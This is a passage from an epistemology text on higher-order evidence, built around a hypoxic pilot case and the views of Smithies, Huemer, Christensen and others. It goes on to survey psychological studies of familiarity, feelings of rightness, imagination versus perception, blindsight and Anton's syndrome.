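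It would be reckless for Aisha to ignore the warning, but it is hard to see how it could affect whether she has reason to believe that she has enough fuel. Suppose her instruments show that she has 412 litres left, burns 58 litres an hour, and has 6 hours and 50 minutes to go. She needs about 396 litres, so these figures entail that she has enough. If the probability that they are all correct is 0.99, the probability that she has enough fuel is at least 0.99. Smithies points out that adding a premise never invalidates an entailment, and that the warning doesn't make the figures less probable. But if Aisha goes by the success rate of pilots at this altitude, she should be only 0.5 confident in her answer.

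Feldman suggested in 2005 that the hypoxia warning is a defeater. Smithies replies that it can't be one in the ordinary sense, because hypoxia doesn't change what the figure of 412 litres supports, whereas red light does change what the look of a wall supports. Christensen notes another difference, that the warning gives Aisha a reason to doubt her sum but gives none to somebody on the ground with the same figures.

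Aisha still has the figures in front of her, whereas the reading on a gauge is usually all you have to go on. This is a reason to doubt that she should treat her own reasoning like a gauge that is right half the time. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating our reasoning as an instrument can't coherently accommodate this kind of defeat if the defeat involves real uncertainty about what rationality requires.

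Huemer's theory can give the natural verdict. The warning justifies Aisha in suspending judgement about whether her belief is justified, and on his 2011 proposal this removes her justification to believe that she has enough fuel. The verdict is the same whether or not she has made a mistake, which seems right, since she can't tell. However, the weaker version of his proposal might not give this verdict, because the warning makes it only as likely as not that she has made a mistake. And if the thin air makes it seem obvious to her that the warning doesn't apply to her, the global principle may let her ignore it, even though pilots crash in that state of mind.

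### Three other answers

Christensen thinks that Aisha can't satisfy three ideals of rationality at once: respecting her evidence about the fuel, respecting her evidence about her own reasoning, and making her beliefs at the two levels fit together. He thinks the best she can do is set aside her evidence about the fuel and suspend judgement. In his similar example about logic, you prove a theorem, check the proof several times, and then learn that someone has probably drugged your coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99 per cent of people, who notice nothing except sweaty palms, and your palms are sweating. Probability theory requires you to be certain of the theorem, but it seems irrational not to doubt the proof. Smithies objects that rationality consists in fitting your beliefs to your evidence, so it can't require you to set any evidence aside. This is unlikely to persuade Christensen,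 who regards respecting the evidence as one ideal among several.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that a pilot who keeps the belief despite the warning still *knows* that there is enough fuel, but is unreasonable, because a disposition to ignore such warnings would lead to false beliefs in many other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her argument against the idea that higher-order evidence defeats justification. If there is a rule that you should believe what your evidence entails, and the warning creates an exception to it, then further evidence could create exceptions to the exception. Either this never ends, or there is some rule that no evidence can override. If we accept such a rule, it is unclear why the original rule couldn't be one.

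The encyclopedia counts her among the *level-splitters*, who hold that Aisha should be confident that she has enough fuel and also believe that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Sophie Horowitz objects that if Aisha can rationally hold both beliefs once, she can do so many times. After twenty such calculations, she could compare her answers with what she believes about the fuel, find that they agree every time, and conclude that the altitude has never affected her. This would be absurd, since she has only checked her answers against themselves.

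Michael Titelbaum's *fixed-point thesis* rules out this combination. According to the thesis, it is never rational to have an a priori false belief about what rationality requires in a given situation. Whether Aisha's figures support her conclusion is an a priori matter, so the warning can't justify her in believing that they don't. But as stated, the thesis rules out only false *beliefs*, and she could still be unsure what the figures support. Smithies endorses a stronger, evidentialist version, on which her evidence makes it certain that the figures support her conclusion.

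### Smithies on ideal and ordinary pilots

Smithies therefore has to say that Aisha's evidence still makes it at least 0.99 probable that she has enough fuel, and also makes it certain that her evidence supports this to that degree. He thinks the warning is evidence about how she has *responded* to her figures, not about what they support. Her total evidence supports both that she has enough fuel and that she probably reached this conclusion by bad reasoning. These two claims are coherent, though the combination may be surprising. Smithies compares Aisha to a mother who knows that the evidence shows her son to be innocent, but suspects that she believes it out of wishful thinking. The mother can consistently think that she believes the right thing for the wrong reason.

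But it would be just as reckless for Aisha to reason that she must have been lucky. Smithies agrees, because he thinks she has only propositional justification and can't base her belief properly on her evidence. If she would ignore this warning, she would also ignore a co-pilot who pointed out a real mistake in her arithmetic, so her belief is too insensitive to what her evidence supports to count as justified or as knowledge. A pilot who is disposed to ignore the warning therefore never knew that there was enough fuel, even before the warning came. A pilot who is disposed to heed it does know this, until the warning makes her give up the belief.

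This explains why Aisha can't justifiably keep her belief, but not why she should suspend judgement. To explain that, Smithies distinguishes the best rule to *follow* from the best rule to *try* to follow. He borrows Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example of Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. It would be best to accept and finish on time. But the professor will probably fail, and accepting without finishing would be worst of all, so in one sense the professor should decline. Similarly, an ideal thinker in Aisha's position would keep the belief and be certain that the evidence supported it. But Aisha isn't ideal, and if she tries to do this she will probably just become dogmatic. So by ordinary standards she should suspend judgement about both the fuel and what her figures support.

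This is a plausible account of what Aisha should do, and it begins to explain how to cope with limitations, which we needed for the case of Iris and the thousandth digit of π. But it isn't clear why the best rule for Iris to try to follow would lead her to be exactly 0.1 confident in each digit.

Smithies's distinction between support and response is harder to apply to an example from Alex Worsnip. The famous detective Miss Marple and her great-niece Mabel search a house for clues to a murder. The clues don't point to anybody, but Miss Marple makes a rare mistake and tells Mabel that they support believing the vicar did it. Her testimony concerns what the clues support, not how well Mabel has reasoned. Worsnip concludes that Mabel's total evidence supports suspending judgement about the vicar, but also supports believing that the evidence incriminates him.

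Smithies answers that when an expert is wrong about what evidence supports, her testimony gives you no evidence that she is right, because your evidence already makes it certain that she is wrong. By ordinary standards, Mabel may still be right to defer to her. This position is consistent, but it means that his notion of evidence doesn't cover asking someone who is better at assessing evidence, which is one of the most familiar ways of learning what evidence shows.

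### Raleigh's objections

Raleigh's *Comments on Smithies* raises several difficulties for this combination of views. One concerns believing p while suspending judgement about whether you have justification, which Smithies treats as irrational in much the same way as Ana's odd belief. In a summary of the comments, Raleigh suggests that this attitude could be quite reasonable for someone with evidence of being unreliable about their own beliefs. If tests showed that Ana is excellent at recognising cups but hopeless at judging which of her beliefs are justified, it would seem sensible for her to believe that there is a cup and leave open whether that belief is justified.

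Smithies can say that this is sensible only by ordinary standards. He can also allow Ana to be unsure whether she has *based* her belief properly, since accessibilism concerns only whether her evidence supports it. But the tests cast doubt on her judgement about both the basing and the support. The example is also a problem for Huemer's 2011 proposal, on which any justification for suspending judgement about J removes her justification to believe that there is a cup. The weaker version, on which only justification for denying J removes it, gives the more natural answer.

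Another objection concerns beliefs that make themselves false. Suppose Ana can hear the rain but is too busy to have formed any belief about the weather. Her evidence makes it 0.95 probable that it is raining and certain that she doesn't believe it is, so the conjunction of the two is 0.95 probable. On Smithies's view, she has propositional justification to believe this conjunction, but if she believed it, the second half would become false and her evidence would change. He calls such propositions *finkish*. Raleigh replies that Ana never had the justification, because her evidence already entailed that the belief would be false if she formed it, and that is a decisive reason not to form it.

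Raleigh is right about what Ana should do if she considers the question. But we can't in general measure support for a proposition by whether it would be true if you believed it. Suppose a patient will recover if she believes she will, and is otherwise likely to die. Before she forms any belief, her evidence doesn't make her recovery probable, even though believing she will recover would make it true. Smithies can therefore keep probability as his measure of support. He would do better to admit that having support for a proposition, in this sense, doesn't always put you in a position to know it.

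Raleigh's remaining case tests the distinction between ideal and ordinary thinkers. Someone has strong but misleading evidence of being a bad reasoner, yet feels sure of the answer to some question and is right. At first this person is an ordinary thinker and, according to Smithies, should suspend judgement. Then an undetectable "rationality ray" turns the person into an ideal thinker. As Raleigh understands Smithies, the person should now believe the answer and also believe that this belief is not doxastically justified. If the ray went on and off every few minutes, the person would have to keep switching between suspending judgement and believing the answer, with no sign of when to switch. This seems to conflict with Smithies's view that you can always tell what rationality requires of you.

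Smithies can reasonably reply that his ordinary standards depend on a person's *evidence* about their limitations, which the ray doesn't affect. By those standards the person should suspend judgement throughout, while by ideal standards they should believe the answer throughout. The ray changes only whether the person can base the belief properly, and Smithies already accepts that people can't always tell this by reflection. But the person then has two conflicting pieces of advice, and which one they can successfully follow depends on something they can't detect. Huemer would give only one piece of advice, because nothing seems different to the person when the ray goes on.

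## What psychological experiments can show

Part of the disagreement between Huemer and Smithies is about psychology. Huemer thinks that remembering and reasoning involve experiences enough like seeing to justify belief in the same way, and Smithies mostly denies this. The case of angry Jack assumes that a belief can change how a face looks. The simple theory of introspection would be easier to accept if people never misjudged their own experience as badly as Magic Feldman does. Psychologists and neurologists have evidence about all these questions, although they collected most of it for other purposes.

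### Familiarity

In 1990 the psychologists Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard flashed a short list of words at people. They then showed a single word behind a screen of visual noise and asked whether it had been on the list. When the noise was lighter and the word easier to read, people were more likely to say that it had been, even when it hadn't. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told people that the noise varied.

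Whittlesea (1993), in *Illusions of Familiarity*, concludes that feelings of familiarity come from an unconscious inference about why something was easy to take in, rather than directly from memory. The inference seems to be selective. Deanne Westerman and colleagues reported in 2002 that ease of reading affected recognition much more when people had earlier seen the words than when they had heard them.

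McGrath doubted that remembered facts come with any special feeling, and Huemer can partly answer him with these experiments. People do seem to have a feeling of having met something before, and experimenters can produce it without any memory. But recognising a word is different from remembering that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the participants may have guessed from how easily they read the word. The closest parallel in Smithies's theory is perceptual memory, which he thinks does have presentational force. Perrin, Michaelian and Sant’Anna argue that the sense of pastness in remembering an event is an *epistemic feeling*, a feeling that comes from monitoring your own mental processes.

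### The feeling of rightness

Valerie Thompson and others have studied a similar feeling in reasoning. In their usual procedure, people give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, then take as long as they like to reconsider. Ackerman and Thompson report in *Meta-Reasoning* (2017) that when the first answer feels very right, people spend little time rethinking it and rarely change it. Answers that come quickly feel more right, whether or not they are correct.

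Quick answers might feel right only because easy questions get quick answers. To test this, Topolinski and Reber varied the delay between a problem, such as an anagram, and a proposed solution. People more often judged a solution correct if it appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, whether or not it was correct. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) varied how long it took people to enter an answer and found no effect on how right it felt. The feeling of rightness therefore seems to depend on how fast the answer comes to mind.

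*Why thinking hard feels bad* (Petrova, 2026) describes recent experiments on the opposite feeling, doubt. Cédric Cortial, Jérôme Prado and Serge Caparos gave people arguments such as "all primates have legs, humans have legs, so humans are primates", which has a true conclusion but is invalid. People answered in under three seconds, rated how much doubt they felt, and then saw the problem again with unlimited time. Those who felt more doubt thought for longer and changed their answers more often. The study relied on people's own reports and used only one type of puzzle.

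It would help Huemer if these feelings were sensitive to logic. In 2016 Trippas and colleagues found that people like valid conclusions more than invalid ones. But *Are logical intuitions only make believe?* reports five preregistered experiments in which this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for surface features of the arguments. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (2025) similarly concludes that the conflict people sense in certain invalid inferences is probably between two rules of thumb, not between a rule of thumb and logic.

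These results make the case of Felix, to whom a fallacy seems valid, look less far-fetched. Ordinary people can feel sure of a fallacy for reasons that have nothing to do with its form, although, unlike Felix, they don't also find modus ponens invalid. But a feeling of rightness may not be what Huemer means by an inferential seeming. You can feel sure of an answer without seeing how it follows from anything. Most of these experiments measure only how sure people feel, so they don't show what it is like for a careful mathematician to follow a proof.

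### Telling seeing from imagining

In 1910 Cheves Perky asked people to imagine objects such as a banana while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects where they were looking. They described what was in the pictures but thought they were imagining it. This matters because presentational force is supposed to distinguish seeing from imagining.

Dijkstra and Fleming ran a modern version online, reported in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023). Participants imagined a pattern of slanted lines while watching moving noise. On the last trial, a real pattern gradually emerged until it was just about detectable. Each person had only one such trial, because people who know that a real pattern may appear start looking for it. In the first experiment, with 272 participants, 41 per cent of those imagining the same pattern judged it was real, compared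 with 25 per cent of those imagining lines at right angles to it.

If people mistook a real pattern for their own imagining, as Perky's participants seemed to, the difference should have gone the other way. Among people imagining the same pattern, those who judged it real also rated their imagery as more vivid on average (3.12 against 2.16). In a second experiment with 339 participants, no pattern appeared, and those who thought one had appeared again reported more vivid imagery (2.80 against 2.29). Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals and treats the result as real if it is strong enough.

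A 2025 brain-imaging study with 26 participants supports this account. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, predicted whether people would judge that a pattern was really there, regardless of whether it was (Neuroscience News, *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails*). People also have limited insight into these mistakes, since Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) found that people's confidence ratings didn't distinguish what they imagined from what was real (*Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*).

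If seeing and imagining differ only in strength, as David Hume thought, Smithies would have to explain why a very vivid image of a cup gives you no reason to believe that there is a cup. But the experiments used patterns that people could barely detect, whereas his example contrasts picturing a cup with seeing one in plain view. Participants may also have *inferred* that a pattern was real because their experience was vivid, without the experience presenting it as real.

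Other evidence suggests that strength alone does not distinguish imagination from perception. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper, points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects, and can often move their images around at will. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that no single cue works in every case. For instance, control is an imperfect sign of imagination, because some images come to mind unbidden and people can also direct their attention when they are really seeing something. They think the brain must weigh several cues to judge what is real. It is still unclear whether the brain also has a dedicated "reality signal", separate from vividness. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *How does your brain know what’s real?*, have identified brain regions where such a signal might be found, as part of a collaboration between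 supporters of rival theories.

### Teng's argument

Smithies denies that the feeling that an inference is rational gives you justification to believe that it is valid. Teng objects that this feeling and presentational force come from similar sources. In outline, the argument is:

1. Processes that monitor your own thinking produce the feeling that an inference is rational.
2. Similar processes produce presentational force.
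3. Feelings that come from similar processes have similar power to justify.
4. So if the feeling of rationality doesn't justify belief by itself, neither does presentational force.

Smithies accepts the "if" clause of the conclusion, so he has to reject one of the premises. The first two premises are empirical, and the third is philosophical. The research on the feeling of rightness supports the first premise.

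For the second, Teng's *A metacognitive account of phenomenal force* describes apparent cases of perception without phenomenal force. In a repeat of Perky's experiment, the experimenters warned people that they might project pictures. One participant, asked to imagine a beach ball while a faint blue circle was on the screen, reported imagining a blue ball and said there was "definitely no" projection. People with *derealization*, a disorder that makes the world feel unreal, describe seeing everything through a fog, yet they recognise faces reliably. There are also apparent cases of force without perception. After experimenters repeatedly paired a faint tone with a light or a checkerboard, many people reported hearing the tone when only the light or checkerboard appeared.

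Teng, in *The Epistemic Insignificance of Phenomenal Force*, adds evidence from schizophrenia. Patients who hear voices often report that the voices feel real. Many also have trouble remembering whether they heard a word or thought of it themselves, and this trouble tends to be worse in patients with more severe hallucinations. Teng infers that a general monitoring system estimates where experiences come from and adds a feeling of reality when it classifies one as coming from outside.

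The evidence for such a system is indirect. The schizophrenia findings are correlations, and a person who describes the world as foggy may still be presented with it, only less forcefully. If Dijkstra and Fleming are right that signal strength alone determines what seems real, the system may not add a separate feeling.

Even if Teng is right about the system, the third premise is doubtful, because two feelings with the same cause may differ in what they can justify. Smithies thinks an experience justifies belief because of what it is like, regardless of its cause. He has to say this about Jill and Vicki, so he can consistently say that force and the feeling of rationality come from the same system but differ in what they are like.

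He can also say that they differ in what they are about. According to Shea, an epistemic feeling is about the mental process it attaches to. The feeling that an inference is rational, for example, is about your reasoning. But when Ana looks at her desk, she experiences the cup as present. In *Presentational Phenomenology*, Chudnoff illustrates the contrast with a blindfolded clairvoyant who walks into a room and immediately knows how it is arranged. Nothing about the room is presented to the clairvoyant as it is to someone who sees it, and adding a strong feeling of being right wouldn't change that.

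Teng replies that presentational force is also about your own mind, with a content like "this is a veridical perception". If so, it can directly justify only a belief about your experience. Ana's justification to believe that there is a cup would then depend on her justification to believe that her experience is accurate, just as a weather app justifies your belief about the temperature only if you have reason to trust the app. This would be a more serious problem for both theories, since Huemer and Smithies agree that Ana doesn't need a reason to trust her experience.

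But Teng hasn't shown that a monitoring system's output must be about what it monitors. When you enter a dark room, your visual system responds to the low light by becoming more sensitive, so you see the furniture better. Your experience is then about the furniture, not the light. A system that monitors the source of Ana's experience could likewise change how the experience presents the cup without giving her any information about the experience itself.

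Huemer can simply agree that the feelings are alike and say that both justify belief. Teng's argument is harder for Smithies to answer. He can reject the third premise, but he then has to say how the two experiences differ in what they are like, without relying on his judgements about what they justify.

### Whether beliefs change how things look

Siegel's *Reply to Fumerton, Huemer, and McGrath* (2013) cites a 2009 study by Jeanine Stefanucci and Dennis Proffitt in which people looking down from a high place greatly overestimated the drop. Those who were more afraid of heights tended to overestimate it more. If fear makes a drop *look* deeper, it might also make Jack's face look angry. But fear might affect people's estimates without changing how the drop looks to them.

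Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl made this kind of objection in a 2016 review, *Cognition does not affect perception*. They argued that none of the many experiments they examined convincingly showed a belief, desire or emotion changing what people see. Sometimes participants may have worked out what the experimenter expected. For example, people judge a hill to be steeper when they are wearing a heavy backpack. But Frank Durgin and colleagues found that this effect disappeared when they told participants the backpack was there to carry equipment for measuring their muscles.

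Another of Firestone and Scholl's objections is named after the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly elongated. Someone once suggested that his eyesight stretched everything, but that wouldn't explain the figures, because he would have seen his canvas stretched too and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to a study in which people who recalled doing something unethical rated the room as darker. They repeated the study but had people match the room's brightness to patches of grey. If guilt made everything look darker, it would have darkened the patches too, and the effect should have disappeared. The effect remained, so guilt probably affected people's answers and not how the room looked.

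Many commentators disagreed with the review, and it doesn't rule out every way a belief could affect experience. Fiona Macpherson has suggested that a belief might produce a mental image, which then mixes with what you see. Dijkstra and Fleming's results are some evidence that mental images can mix with perception, at least when people imagine deliberately and the real pattern is very faint. The experiments with tones also suggest that learned expectations can produce an experience. But Jill's case remains largely hypothetical, because neither set of experiments shows a belief changing how a face in plain view looks, and learning by repetition that a tone goes with a light is much more reasonable than believing for no reason that Jack is angry.

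### Blindsight

Tucker suggests that blindsight patients guess well because they have weak seemings, which fits his view that seemings are distinct from visual images. Some patients' reports support this. Lawrence Weiskrantz, who studied blindsight from the 1970s, found that patients sometimes feel that something has happened in the blind area, especially when a stimulus moves fast, although they insist that they don't see it. Other patients report nothing and still guess well. Tucker has to suppose that these patients have seemings too weak to notice or report, and the only evidence for such seemings is the guessing they are supposed to explain.

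The reports may also be misleading. In 2008 Morten Overgaard and colleagues let a patient rate visual clarity on a four-point scale instead of answering yes or no. On this scale, the patient reported faint awareness in the damaged part of the visual field, and answered more accurately when awareness was greater. Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that blindsight in general is poor conscious vision that patients are reluctant to call seeing. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau have defended the traditional view against him.

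If Phillips is right, patients have faint visual experiences, and Huemer and Smithies can both say that these provide a little justification. Smithies would then lose his real-life example of perceptual information that gives a person no reason for belief. Susan would still be a possible case, but readers who liken her to actual patients might be relying on a mistaken idea of what those patients experience.

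### Anton's syndrome

In 1899 the neurologist Gabriel Anton described patients who had lost a sense through brain damage without noticing. In Anton's syndrome, now named after him, people blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. They walk into furniture, describe things that aren't there, and may blame their mistakes on poor light.

This looks like the kind of error Magic Feldman makes. If it introspectively seems to a patient that she has visual experience when she has none, Smithies and a global phenomenal conservative will disagree about whether she is justified in believing that she has it, as they do about Magic Feldman. Neither theory implies that such patients can't exist.

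But the patient may be having visual experiences. In 1995 Georg Goldenberg and colleagues described a woman who had lost almost all of her primary visual cortex and at first denied being blind. She could still form mental images, and sounds or touches seemed to produce them, so she might claim to see an object that she had just heard. Goldenberg and colleagues suggested that she mistook these images for sight. If the images felt just like seeing, then things really did look to her as she said, and she was wrong about the world but not about her experience. She would be more like Vicki than like Magic Feldman. If the images felt like ordinary imagining, she was wrong about her own experience.

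It is hard to tell which description is correct, because the main evidence about her experience is her own report, which we have reason to doubt. Brain scans could help, but researchers learn what a pattern of brain activity means partly by comparing it with the reports of people they trust. Some patients with the syndrome are also confused or have poor memories, so their claims may not express settled beliefs.

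### From a feeling to a reason

Suppose experiments showed that exactly the same feeling accompanies seeing a cup, recognising a word and following a proof. Huemer could say that the feeling justifies belief in all three cases. A reliabilist would want to know how often the feeling accompanies a true belief, and might trust it in perception but not in logic. Smithies might have to give up either his claim that only perception and perceptual memory have presentational force or the claim that such force is always enough for some justification, though the experiments wouldn't show which.

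Experimental results can still change what particular people should believe, because they are evidence. If you have read that quick answers feel right whether or not they are correct, you have a reason to check your next quick answer. Huemer can count this finding as a defeater. *Testing for the phenomenal* (2020), a paper on philosophical intuitions, argues that such findings can help philosophers judge how much to rely on their own intuitions, which would include those about Norman and Vicki.

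But the advice follows from the finding only if it is unreasonable to trust a feeling once you know that it doesn't depend on the truth. When Whittlesea, Jacoby and Girard told participants about the visual noise, the participants stopped treating ease of reading as a sign of memory. The data don't show that they were right to stop. That is a judgement about justification, which Huemer and Smithies would both have made without the data.
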